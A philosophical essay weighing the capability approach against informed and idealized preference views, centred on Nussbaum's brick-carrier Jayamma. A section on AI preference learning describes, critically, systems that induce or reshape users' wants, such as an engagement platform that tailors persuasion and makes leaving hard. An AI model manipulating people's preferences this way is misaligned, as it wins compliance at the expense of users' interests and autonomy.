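# Do informed or idealized preferences already capture what the capability approach adds?

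## The capability critique and the reply from better preferences

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be, whereas older methods measure satisfaction or wealth. The economist Amartya Sen introduced it in lectures in 1979. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who began working with Sen in 1986, later built a partial theory of justice on it, and the United Nations Development Programme uses it as an alternative to counting income per head.

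The capability approach's chief rival in economics holds that one situation is better for a person than another if she prefers it. Some philosophers go further and hold preferentism, the view that only satisfying a person's preferences makes her better off. Sen and Nussbaum object that people who have had very little often come to want very little, so that a bad life can satisfy them. Defenders of preferences reply that we should look at what people would want if they knew more and thought better. If that reply works, the capability approach may add nothing of its own. The question also matters to AI developers, who train their systems partly on what people prefer.

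### What a bicycle is good for

A bicycle is a resource. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as cycling to work, being well nourished or taking part in politics. The real opportunity to cycle to work is a *capability*, which a person can have even if she prefers to take the bus. The pleasure of riding is one of the things economists have meant by utility.

Owning a bicycle does not guarantee the capability to get around on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains that this also depends on the owner's body and training, on local customs (in some societies women are not free to ride) and on whether there are decent roads. This is the core of the case against measuring well-being by resources. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) makes the same case with an example of two poor people. One has more money and eats more food,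 but also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, and so is worse nourished than the other. The richer person is better off in one sense, but Sen thinks this person obviously does not have the higher standard of living.

Utility fails in a different way, since a person can enjoy a resource she cannot use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* imagines a person without legs who, by some quirk, finds the bicycle delightful. Her utility is high, but she still has no transport. Her delight does not show that she would be indifferent to transport if she could have it.

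Sen's lectures consider each of the usual meanings of utility. If utility means pleasure, then a poor, overworked and ill person whom religion or propaganda has made content is doing well, which Sen finds impossible to believe. He thinks happiness matters, but not that it is all that matters. If utility means choice, the problem is that people choose for many reasons besides their own benefit, such as national pride or the good of a great aunt.

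Sen makes two separate arguments about desire. The first is that we want things because we value them, and not usually the other way round. "I want it because I value it" makes sense as an answer to a question, while "I value it because I want it" is usually baffling. The second is that people defeated by hardship lose the courage to want what luckier people want with confidence, so the strength of their desires is a biased measure of what they value. This second argument applies to wants that hardship has shaped, while the first, if sound, applies to all wants, including well-informed ones.

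### Jayamma at the brick kiln

Nussbaum's *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to a 2000 book, describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Trivandrum, in southern India, for about forty-five years. She worked eight hours a day, moving 500 to 700 bricks, twenty at a time, on a plank on her head, and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men typically carry bricks for a while and then move up to moulding them or loading the kiln, which is lighter and less dangerous and pays up to twice as much. Employers never considered women for those jobs or let them learn the skills. Jayamma also did all the housework, and she supported the children because her husband usually spent his wages on tobacco, drink and meals out.

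Jayamma did not protest. Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* that Jayamma accepted the pay and the lack of promotion as the way things were and would be. In Nussbaum's judgement, Jayamma did not even sense that anyone was wronging her.

Suppose policy should follow people's *actual preferences*, the rankings they now have, as shown by their choices or statements. Jayamma went to the kiln every day for decades and demanded nothing. On that evidence, the wage structure frustrates none of her preferences, so there is no reason to change it for her sake. The Stanford entry draws the same conclusion about utilitarianism, under which the principle of equal pay has no independent weight if women are satisfied with lower wages.

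Nussbaum rejects this because the evidence comes from the arrangement in dispute. Habit, fear and low expectations helped to form Jayamma's wants, and a policy that takes those wants as given leaves no basis for criticising whatever produced them. Philosophers call such wants *adaptive preferences*, meaning preferences that have adjusted to a restricted set of options. Nussbaum still thinks wants matter, and she rejects just as firmly what she calls platonism, the view that experts could settle what is good for Jayamma without caring what Jayamma thinks of it.

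Some details fit this use of the case less neatly. In the introduction Nussbaum also writes that Jayamma "feels she has a bad deal" but sees no way of changing it. Jayamma also refuses to become a domestic servant, partly because she sees servants as allied with an enemy class. She does not sound like a woman whom hardship has taught to be content. A person can prefer a moulder's wage and keep quiet because asking is useless, and her silence is then much better evidence about her prospects than about her wants. On this reading, the case counts much more against inferring preferences from conduct than against preferences as such. On Nussbaum's own reading, Jayamma's wants have shrunk. The case remains a good test partly because both readings are open, and a defender of preferences needs a response to each.

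### Repairing the preferences

Defenders of preferences seldom want to count all of a person's actual preferences as they stand. They distinguish these from two improved kinds. Her *informed preferences* are the rankings she forms with accurate information and careful judgement. People sometimes form such preferences, so others can sometimes observe them. Her *fully idealized preferences* are the rankings she would have with all the relevant facts and faultless reasoning. The economist John Harsanyi called something close to these a person's "true" preferences. Nobody has ever been in that position, so we have to infer what these preferences would be. An *idealized-preference view* is any view on which informed or fully idealized preferences, rather than actual ones, determine what is good for a person.

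A preference theorist can reply that if ignorance and resignation have spoiled what Jayamma wants, the fault lies in those particular wants, and a sensible preference standard would not rely on them. It would rely on what she would want if she understood what other arrangements were possible and could think about them carefully and without fear. Presumably she would want the chance to learn moulding and earn a moulder's wage, which is just what a capability theorist wants for her. On this view, the critique does not apply to a standard based on these corrected preferences.

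The reply is attractive because it keeps a person's good connected to her own point of view, which many philosophers regard as a condition on any account of well-being. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Peter Railton's version of the condition, that what is good for someone must be something that person would find at least somewhat attractive "if he were rational and aware". Sen also gives the reply some support. He objects in *The Standard of Living* that desire is a poor guide to what a person would value on "serious and fearless reflection", and a defender of idealized preferences can adopt that phrase to state the view.

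Some field evidence also supports the reply from better preferences. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they pressed the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to go back. Nussbaum uses the case to argue against relying on actual preferences, and it is strong evidence for that conclusion. But it also shows that, once better informed, the women came to want what the capability theorist thought they lacked.

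The two camps may be closer than their rhetoric suggests. The early version of the Stanford entry concluded that nobody had yet shown every form of utilitarianism to be vulnerable to the capability critique. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* concedes that the capability approach sometimes amounts to a desire-fulfilment account of well-being. To that extent, adaptation is a problem for capability theorists too.

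### Training an assistant on preferences

Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want or ought to want, is structured like preference-based economics. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the usual procedure as inferring preferences from behaviour or feedback and then optimising a system to satisfy them.

*Preference learning* is the best-known way of doing this with AI assistants. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such picks and train a separate model to predict them. This model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would pick one answer over the other. In a common version, if the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person picks the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)). Equal scores give an even chance, a one-point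 lead gives about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high predicted scores. This is one of several training stages, and developers may give the people comparing answers detailed instructions. Within this stage, though, an idea of what makes an answer good can influence the assistant only through the picks.

These picks differ somewhat from the preferences that welfare economists have in mind, because they rank answers rather than lives and often come from a hired rater rather than the user whom the answer will affect. The capability critique still applies. For example, someone in Jayamma's position might ask how to carry bricks with less neck pain. If people like her reliably pick an answer about posture alone over one that also mentions the moulding jobs, the scoring model learns to score answers that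 mention the jobs lower.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) was early to apply the capability critique to AI systems that infer what people want from their behavior. Gabriel drew on Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation, and warned that an AI system guided by preferences alone could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. Gabriel also considered the reply from better preferences as it applies to AI, which is that the system should do what a person would want if she were rational and informed.

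More recent writers worry that an AI system can shape the wants its developers then use to judge it. Jayamma's case does not raise this worry, because poverty and custom had shaped her wants before anyone measured them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a platform that learns which emotional states keep people engaged, tailors its persuasion to each of them and makes leaving psychologically difficult. The paper argues that satisfying a preference the platform has induced is not the same as flourishing. *Constructive Alignment* likewise objects that if satisfying expressed preferences is the whole standard, nothing distinguishes a system that respects people from one that wins their compliance by changing what they want.

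Both objections are strong against actual preferences, but it is less clear that they favour capabilities over idealized preferences. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* presents its point as the capability insight in a new setting. Yet the flourishing it contrasts with induced preference comes from commitments that are informed, reflectively endorsed and open to revision, and a defender of idealized preferences could accept nearly all of this. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls purely preference-based alignment structurally inadequate, in part because preferences are unstable. Instability by itself seems a weak ground, since the preferences of the women in Andhra Pradesh were also unstable and changed for the better. How a change comes about is what matters, and the idealized-preference view is an attempt to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

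### Three senses of "capture"

The claim that better preferences "capture" what the capability approach adds can mean at least three things, and an argument that succeeds for one may fail for the others.

"Capture" can mean that an idealized-preference view and the capability approach always agree about whether a person is badly off in some respect. This is a demanding claim, since one counterexample refutes it. Nussbaum finds "considerable convergence" between her list of central capabilities and what people would want if they were informed, which is much weaker than agreement in every case.

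It can mean *the same reason for the verdict*. People may agree that exclusion from moulding is bad for Jayamma but disagree about why. On an idealized-preference view, it is bad for her because she would want the chance to do the work if she thought it through. Nussbaum would appeal to what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and could add that this is why a clear-headed Jayamma would want the chance. This disagreement parallels Sen's remark about wanting and valuing, and agreement over cases will not settle it.

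It can also mean *the same practical guidance*. An official who cares about capabilities would find out whether the kilns teach women to mould bricks. One who cares about fully idealized preferences has to estimate what Jayamma would want in circumstances that have never existed, and Nussbaum doubts that anyone could do this without relying on some independent idea of what is good for people. The two officials might accept theories that agree on every case and still collect different evidence, make different mistakes and choose different policies. Conversely, theories that disagree only in far-fetched examples may recommend the same thing in every case that an official or the developer of an AI assistant will ever meet.

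## The case for informed and laundered preferences

An official who wants to follow Jayamma's fully idealized preferences has to decide which of her present wants to correct, and how. Defenders of the idealized-preference view have worked out several procedures for doing this. They agree that the corrected wants must still be the person's own, but disagree about what the correction involves.

### Harsanyi's "true" preferences

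Harsanyi gave the standard version in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, that in deciding what is good or bad for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He argues for it partly by rejecting other measures of a person's good. He rejects pleasure, which earlier utilitarians used, because someone who gives a friend a present usually wants to please the friend more than himself. The philosopher G. E. Moore used states of mind that he thought worth having in themselves, such as the appreciation of art, but Harsanyi does not see how anyone could prove that people who want other things ought to want these.

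But people sometimes want what is bad for them. Harsanyi thinks this can only mean that what they want conflicts with their own deeper preferences. So he distinguishes a person's "manifest" preferences, the actual preferences her behaviour shows, from her "true" ones. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Her true preferences are roughly her fully idealized ones, with the added condition that she is in "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". He thinks only true preferences should guide policy.

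In Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, wrongly believing that it works better than A. He wants to get well, so we take his own aim seriously by giving weight to the preference for A that he would have if he knew the facts. Addiction is a harder case because the aim itself is in dispute. If a drug user decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and goes to a doctor for help, Harsanyi accepts that he really prefers to stop, however often he gives in. If another user thinks just as carefully and decides to carry on, Harsanyi says we must accept that too. Careful thought does not have to lead everyone to the answer that looks sensible. Harsanyi mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly.

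In this later paper Harsanyi calls true preferences "informed preferences". The definition still requires all the relevant information, so they remain fully idealized, and a person's actual rankings may not match them. Harsanyi suggests two ways to estimate them. One is to reason from the person's other preferences, as with Ron and his wish to recover. The other is to look at people who know the thing being valued. If most of them prize it, someone who shows no interest in it would probably prize it too if she knew more, unless something about her would stop her from enjoying it.

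Even with such an estimate, Harsanyi would allow coercion only where people would otherwise do themselves utterly intolerable damage or seriously harm others, though he adds that nobody is obliged to buy an alcoholic another drink.

A well-informed and clear-headed person might still enjoy cruelty. Harsanyi therefore leaves sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the total that policy should maximise, while admitting that they may be true preferences. He argues that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Excluding malice differs from correcting Ron's mistake because it concerns what other people owe to the malicious, not what is good for them. By Harsanyi's definition, a clear-headed sadist who gets his way may well be better off, even though the rest of us have no reason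 to help him.

### Brandt's therapy

The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to test whether desires are rational without relying on anyone's judgement about what is worth wanting. His *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) calls the test cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly pictures, as vividly as possible, the likely results of satisfying a desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. Nussbaum quotes Brandt's description of this process as "value-free reflection" on available information. The process excludes the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it.

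Brandt expected the therapy to remove four kinds of mistake. Some desires depend on false beliefs, and others on generalising from untypical examples. A culture can also instil aversions that direct experience would never have produced, such as Brandt's examples of aversions to collecting garbage and to marrying someone of another race, religion or nationality. Finally, early deprivation can make a desire abnormally strong. A woman wrote to the column Dear Abby about her husband, who had grown up fatherless during the Depression and had since become quite wealthy. He was so obsessed with saving for his old age that he bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread, and he was making his family miserable. Brandt noted that laboratory rats also hoard food after a period without it. He thought a desire like the husband's would weaken once the person recognised its cause.

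The husband's case fits Jayamma's poorly, because his early poverty made him want too much, while Sen and Nussbaum worry about people whose poverty has led them to want too little. Brandt's definition can still cover such people, since a desire that the therapy would produce counts as rational even if the person does not have it yet. But his example gives no reason to expect that people will gain a missing desire by facing the cause of its absence.

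Brandt tests a desire by whether it would survive therapy, while Harsanyi relies on what the person would judge, and the two tests can give different results. If an addict's craving survives the therapy, Brandt has to call it rational, even if the addict is convinced that he would be better off without it. Harsanyi finds this unacceptable and asks why the addict should let an arbitrary psychological procedure overrule his considered judgement. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, also concludes that Brandt's account is unworkable as it stands. Harsanyi's version looks better here, although he gives up Brandt's attempt to specify the correction in detail.

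### Advice from a better-informed self

Becoming fully informed would change a person, which is a problem for the simple formula that what is good for her is whatever she would want if she knew everything. A fully informed Jayamma would not want lessons in moulding bricks, because she would already know how to do it, but the real Jayamma might need them badly. Philosophers call this kind of error the conditional fallacy.

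In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton tries to avoid it by asking the informed self for advice. In the passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with faultless reasoning about means and ends. We then ask this idealized self, A+, "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" in A's actual circumstances. Railton's example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who craves milk. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, so if Lonnie understood this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

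James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) ties a person's good to informed desires, roughly those she would have if she appreciated what their objects are like. Griffin saw a problem in the case of someone who dislikes caviar but would love it after training his palate. His informed desire seems to be for caviar, yet eating it tonight would not benefit him. Harsanyi replies that this describes the options too loosely. The man would want caviar only with a trained palate. Railton's advisor, A+, would reach the same answer, since A+ knows what A's palate is like.

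Arneson (1989) argues that distributive equality is best understood as equal opportunity for welfare, so he needs a measure of welfare that can be used in politics among citizens who disagree about how to live. As Voorhoeve explains in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Arneson takes a person's welfare to be the degree to which she satisfies the preferences she would have on her own behalf after extended deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Arneson calls the good on this conception "an empty basket", which each person's considered evaluations fill, so the state does not have to endorse anyone's view of the good life.

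### Goodin on dirty preferences

Harsanyi deals with malice in two paragraphs, but the political philosopher Robert Goodin gives it a whole chapter, "Laundering Preferences", in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. He begins with the problem that a theory concerned only with satisfying wants cannot distinguish between the benefit a starving person gets from food and the benefit he gets from indulging his sadism. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which block certain outcomes however many people want them. Goodin would rather exclude the offending preferences from the count. A right may prevent a degrading law, but he thinks a state already shows citizens disrespect if it even weighs other people's wish to degrade them.

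It is hard to say which preferences to drop without bringing in an outside ideal of how to live. Goodin wants to remain "want-regarding", that is, to judge outcomes only by what people want. He thinks this is possible because people have reasons for their wants and also have other wants, including some about their own wants. He would set aside a choice that misrepresents the chooser's preferences because she lacked information or failed to foresee what she would want later. He would also set aside a desire that she acts on only through weakness of will and wishes she did not have. In an example he borrows from Gerald Dworkin, a driver knows the risks but refuses to fasten his seat belt, even though nearly everything else he wants to do depends on his health. In each case, the person's own wants justify ignoring one of them.

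Cruel and meddlesome preferences need different arguments, because people may hold them wholeheartedly. Goodin suggests that people might agree to mutual tolerance, each giving up the wish to interfere if everyone else does too. He also adapts an argument of Hegel's. A sadist who enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog depends on other people recognising the man's greater dignity, so his own desire implies that public policy should protect that dignity. Goodin also repeats Harsanyi's point that we count other people's preferences out of sympathy, which cannot require us to help with torture.

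These arguments vary in strength. A sadist who just likes the sound of screaming has no stake in anyone's dignity. The bargain protects people whose tolerance the majority might need one day, and Goodin concedes that the majority will never need the tolerance of some minorities. The argument from sympathy is the most convincing, but it relies on our reasons for counting preferences at all, not on anything the sadist wants. Goodin also allows that we may want to launder preferences more thoroughly than these arguments permit, and that we would then have to fall back on ideals.

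He does have some evidence that people launder their own preferences when they decide together. Anthropologists who studied village meetings in Thailand found that people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that community values carried more weight as the discussion went on. This might be a reason for governments to consult meetings as well as surveys, although men who dominate a meeting could easily keep a woman like Jayamma quiet.

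### Jayamma's acceptance, filter by filter

If Jayamma wanted a moulder's wage all along and kept quiet because asking was pointless, her silence didn't show that she preferred low pay. Goodin's distinction between choice and preference explains this case without therapy or an ideal advisor. Those filters matter if, as Nussbaum reads the case, Jayamma has stopped wanting anything better.

*Facts* come first. After about forty-five years at the kiln, Jayamma must already have known that men moved up and women did not. She may have known less about what was possible. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor who made videos with SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in Ahmedabad. Datania says that when poor women see other poor women working as health workers on video, they conclude that they could learn the job too. In his 1992 Nobel address, the economist Gary Becker similarly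 argued that women and minorities often get too little training because they have grown up believing that they cannot do certain things. If Jayamma thought women were unable to mould bricks, she was wrong, and learning this would end her acceptance. But if she thought only that her employers would never give way, she may have been right, and more facts would not have changed her mind.

Careful *reasoning* would then have to address the inference from "this will not change" to "this is not worth wanting". The inference is bad because whether the employers will ever let Jayamma mould bricks has no bearing on whether she would be better off doing it. Her other wants make it fairly clear that she would be, since she had children to support and moulding was lighter, safer and better paid. Her acceptance of low pay would most likely end at this step. She would need no special knowledge, only to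 separate two questions that a tired person would understandably confuse.

She might still feel that better work is not for people like her, or dread asking. Harsanyi's condition about *state of mind* covers such feelings, and Brandt's therapy is supposed to remove the influence of prestige and the aversions that a culture instils. Harsanyi never specifies which states of mind qualify, and Nussbaum doubts that he could do so without assuming values his theory was supposed to avoid. But most people would want to be free of fear and feelings of worthlessness before making an important decision.

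Even after Jayamma stops accepting her situation, she might act exactly as before. Railton's advisor may well tell her to go on carrying bricks and say nothing, because at that kiln, with those employers, she could lose her job if she complained. The same advisor would presumably agree that she would be better off if the kiln trained women. An official has to ask whether training would make her better off, because an official can change what the kiln offers and Jayamma cannot.

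Laundering affects how the preferences of the other people in Jayamma's story count. If some of the men resented women and wanted to keep them out of moulding for that reason, Harsanyi and Goodin would give that preference no weight. Her husband's taste for tobacco and meals out is selfish but not malicious, so it still counts and is weighed against what Jayamma and the children would want.

### What the view claims over capabilities

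On Jayamma, then, the idealized-preference view plausibly reaches the capability theorist's verdict, and its defenders think it also explains that verdict better. Harsanyi argues this against the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that people want things like friendship because they see that these things are good, a view close to Sen's remark about wanting and valuing. Harsanyi replies that we know friends are good for us because we know from experience that they satisfy our need for company and emotional support, and our desire to have a good time. On his view, friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures that could not enjoy one another's company, even if they understood that allies are useful.

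This shows that what is good for a creature depends on what the creature is like. But a capability theorist can agree and say that friendship is good for human beings because of human nature, whether or not a particular person wants it. Harsanyi's argument is more persuasive about individuals. He imagines Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history because he expects to find it more satisfying. An observer might reasonably say that Peter has misjudged his talents or his chances of a job. But if the observer says that mathematics is intrinsically the higher calling, and Peter has no wish to choose by that standard, Harsanyi sees no argument that could show he should. Jayamma's refusal to become a domestic servant is similar. The work might have been easier on her neck, but if she would still refuse it after knowing and considering everything, then on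 this view the kiln was better for her.

The idealized-preference view also needs no list of goods. Harsanyi does supply one, much like a capability theorist's, which includes physical and economic security, health, freedom to control one's own life, suitable work, love and knowledge. But he offers it as a generalisation about what people basically want, and a person's own preferences determine how much each item matters to her. He objects that Scanlon's theory gives no way to tell which of two people has the more valuable assortment of goods. Arneson's view specifies no goods at all, which has the further political advantage that citizens who would never agree on a list can each recognise their own aims in the result.

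Voorhoeve doubts that informed preferences can replace a list of valuable goods. He imagines Paul, a struggling artist who would hate to turn into a contented banker. On a scale from 0 to 1, Paul now gives that future 0.3, but if he became the banker he might give the same life a 1. Neither score need rest on ignorance or bad reasoning, so we cannot choose between them by idealizing his preferences. Voorhoeve suggests returning to a list of goods that people with many different ideas of a good life would recognise as valuable.

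## Preference views that rely on unfelt or merely possible preferences

Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton try to correct wants that have gone wrong. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, the philosopher H. E. Baber (2017) argues that Jayamma's wants needed no correction. On Baber's account, Jayamma preferred a better job throughout her years at the kiln, even if she never felt a wish for one. If so, the kiln's wages never met a preference standard, and we can condemn them by that standard without appealing to therapy or an ideal advisor.

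### Preferring what one does not crave

Baber complains that critics use "desire" and "preference" interchangeably. A desire is for one thing, while a preference ranks one thing above another, so a person can prefer *x* to *y* without desiring either. For example, a woman may stay with a violent husband because she believes she would otherwise be homeless. She is better off in the marriage than she would be on the street, but that doesn't mean she is doing well. On this reading, preferentism implies only that one situation is better for someone than another, not that either is good.

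Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose. A person prefers *x* to *y* if she would choose *x* over *y* after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. She need not feel anything, and she can be wrong about her own preferences. Someone who signs up for Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may still prefer Sanskrit.

The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated adaptive preference with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster thinks the fox's desire disappears and then returns when the grapes come within reach. Baber replies that the fox would have jumped for them at any time if he could have got them, so his preference never changed. He lost only the craving, which spared him some frustration. She gives Jayamma a ranking of the same shape, from best to worst:

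1. A better job, and no outrage or frustration
2. Her current lousy job, and no outrage or frustration
3. Her current lousy job, with outrage and frustration

Jayamma's employers had ruled out the first option, so her calm shows only that she preferred the second to the third. She would have been better off with the better job even if she had never longed for it.

This ranking alone does not show that Jayamma is *badly* off. Baber says that preference rankings have no top, and that her own favourite bundle combines limitless wealth with complete idleness. A contented millionaire also has unreachable lines above the one he is on. We have to compare him with Jayamma to say that she is badly off and he is not, and Baber grants that preferentism needs a further principle to say who should get what. One principle she mentions is to judge a society by its worst-off member, but identifying that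 member already requires comparing people. Another, from Sen, multiplies average income by 1 − *G*, where *G* is the Gini index of inequality, so it measures income rather than preferences. Baber also cannot easily bring desires back to settle what is good for a person. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that a view risks incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us.

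Baber infers that Jayamma would have taken a better job partly from what similar women did when their options improved. Vasanti, another woman whose life Nussbaum describes, had a husband who beat her, but she stayed for years because she expected to be destitute if she left. She went when she discovered that her family would take her back, contrary to custom. The women in Andhra Pradesh demanded clean water once they thought they might get it, and Baber doubts that they would earlier have said they liked dirty water. She contrasts them with the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, one of whom begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. The hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance, so their preferences really had changed.

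An official can test for such a preference by checking whether people take a better option once they believe it is real. But the test cannot distinguish a preference a woman already had from one she formed when she saw the option. The programme in Andhra Pradesh encouraged the women as well as informing them, so their later demands could reflect either kind of preference. Baber calls Nussbaum's description of Jayamma's state of mind highly speculative, but nobody offered Jayamma a moulder's job, so Baber's own confidence that she would eagerly take better work is also an inference. Nussbaum's remark that Jayamma feels she has a bad deal does support that inference.

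### How much idealization comes back

Baber is defending informed preferences, though her argument may look like a defence of actual ones. In a footnote she says that preference here means informed preference, "as it must in any account of well-being as preference satisfaction". Her view is therefore very close to Harsanyi's, and differs mainly in how much correction she thinks people like Jayamma need.

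Jayamma needs hardly any information, since she would only have to find the better job among her options. The women in Andhra Pradesh needed some facts about what they could get. But Baber also allows for ignorance of moral codes other than one's own, and the information condition matters much more there. She cites surveys in which many women accepted wife-beating in some circumstances, including 96 per cent of women in Rwanda. In Nigeria the figure fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and in Benin from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. She suggests that many of these women were reporting the local rules rather than endorsing them, and that they answered differently once they knew how people live elsewhere.

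Some of the evidence fits this view. A study of seven African countries found that secondary or higher education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating. But schooling and money may also give a woman the means to leave, so the study does not isolate the effect of information. And a woman who learns that other societies forbid wife-beating still has to judge whether her own society's rule is wrong. Baber accepts that some women might know all the alternatives and still prefer to live under a rule that permits it. Her theory implies that these women are better off under that rule. How serious a problem this is depends largely on how often adapted preferences survive full knowledge of the alternatives.

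Baber's view that people need little correction also affects what she would have governments and charities do. She thinks it insulting to tell poor women that their preferences are deformed, and calls consciousness-raising programmes wasteful and humiliating. She would rather give people money and public goods such as decent roads, reliable electricity and adequate policing. Her advice differs from Nussbaum's even where the two agree about who is badly off. It also fits poorly with the cases they both discuss. By Baber's own account, the women in Andhra Pradesh lacked information, which cash does not supply. Cash would have eased Jayamma's household budget, but the kiln owners could still have refused to train women. Baber also wants to dismantle unjust institutions, and at the kiln that would probably have mattered more than the money.

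### Changing the person or changing the kiln

Someone who cannot get what she wants can avoid frustration through *life-improvement*, which changes her conditions to satisfy her wants, or *life-adjustment*, which changes her so that she stops wanting. Most people think improvement is better, other things being equal, and Baber thinks her account explains why. Baber is a dieter who has trained herself not to crave cheese. If well-being were only a matter of satisfying felt desires, she would lose nothing by going without it. But she would still choose cheese over tofu if it did not make her gain weight, so on her account a convincing low-calorie Stilton would make her better off. Jayamma's calm is likewise a life-adjustment, and a job as a moulder would be a life-improvement.

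The explanation works only if the preference outlasts the craving. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, asks what happens if we change the preference. A preference is satisfied when it matches the world, and we can make them match by changing either one. Sometimes it seems right to change the preference. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve, her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. If one partner wants to honeymoon by the sea and the other in the mountains, and they can afford only one trip, one of them has to change preference for both to be satisfied.

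Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her very strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she will strongly want it to have died on a Tuesday. If only preference satisfaction matters, we ought to connect everyone to the machine. Once connected, Jayamma would prefer carrying bricks and turn down moulding even if the owner offered it, so the argument from unfelt preferences would no longer apply to her.

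One remedy is to satisfy people's existing preferences first and change them only when that is impossible. Zinke thinks this rule fits our intuitions but doubts that preference satisfaction can justify it, since the natural reasons for it concern autonomy, or forming one's own preferences. Baber cannot easily use those reasons, because she values autonomy only as a means to getting what one prefers. She suggests that fooling oneself into thinking the grapes are sour may be a better strategy than deliberately training oneself not to want them, because it takes less effort.

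She could reply that we should judge the machine by the ranking Jayamma has before it alters her, and by that ranking the machine does nothing to get her a better job. This is sensible, but it needs a reason for giving the earlier ranking priority. Bykvist describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she stays single, so she will later prefer whichever life she turned down. Consulting only her present ranking avoids this problem, but it means deciding in advance that her later preferences do not count.

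### Preferences a person could easily have had

Baber's earlier paper, *Worlds, Capabilities and Well-Being* (2010), offers another way to resist the machine, because it counts possible preferences as well as actual ones. It rebuilds Sen's capability approach as a theory about preferences. A possible preference is *nearby* if the person could easily have had it. This depends on how closely her counterpart, the version of her who has that preference in another possible situation, resembles her in psychology and circumstances. The closer the resemblance, the more it matters to the real person's well-being that she could satisfy what the counterpart wants. A situation is also better if it is *fruitful*, meaning that it allows her to satisfy many further preferences, actual or nearby. On this view, the problem with deformed preferences is that people who have them are satisfied with fruitless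 situations.

Suppose Jayamma has truly come to prefer carrying bricks. At one kiln, women may only carry. At another, the owner will train any woman as a moulder if she asks, and Jayamma still chooses to carry. Both kilns satisfy her actual preference. But she could easily have wanted to mould bricks if her neck had been worse, if her children had needed more money, or if she had known one woman who did the job. Only the second kiln would satisfy her in those situations. If we give her actual preference an illustrative weight of 1 and the preference in each nearby situation a weight of 0.5, the first kiln scores 1 and the second scores 2.5. A remote wish to captain a ship might get 0.01 and would hardly matter. A preferentist can therefore agree with Sen that the second kiln is better for Jayamma without claiming that moulding is good in itself.

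The result depends on which preferences are near. In the example, a small change in Jayamma's circumstances is enough to change her mind, but it might take a large one if deprivation had affected her more deeply. Baber accepts that the wish for a better life could be remote for women whom hardship has beaten down enough, but she thinks Nussbaum's stories suggest that it is usually near. Where only aggressive therapy or propaganda could produce the wish, she thinks we are right to question the value of a programme meant to improve people's lives. A capability theorist will think this is backwards, because deprivation then counts as least wrong where it has changed people's preferences most. The theory also doesn't fully answer the example of the machine, because if the machine would have worked in every similar situation, Jayamma would not want to mould bricks in any of them.

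Jayamma could as easily have been slightly more resigned as slightly more hopeful. If she were more resigned, she might prefer a kiln that kept women away from moulding altogether. We cannot dismiss that preference as less clear-headed without bringing back the filter. Fruitfulness helps, since a ban on women moulders prevents more than it makes possible. But to use it we have to count the preferences that each situation could satisfy, and this kind of counting causes problems in formal rankings of option sets.

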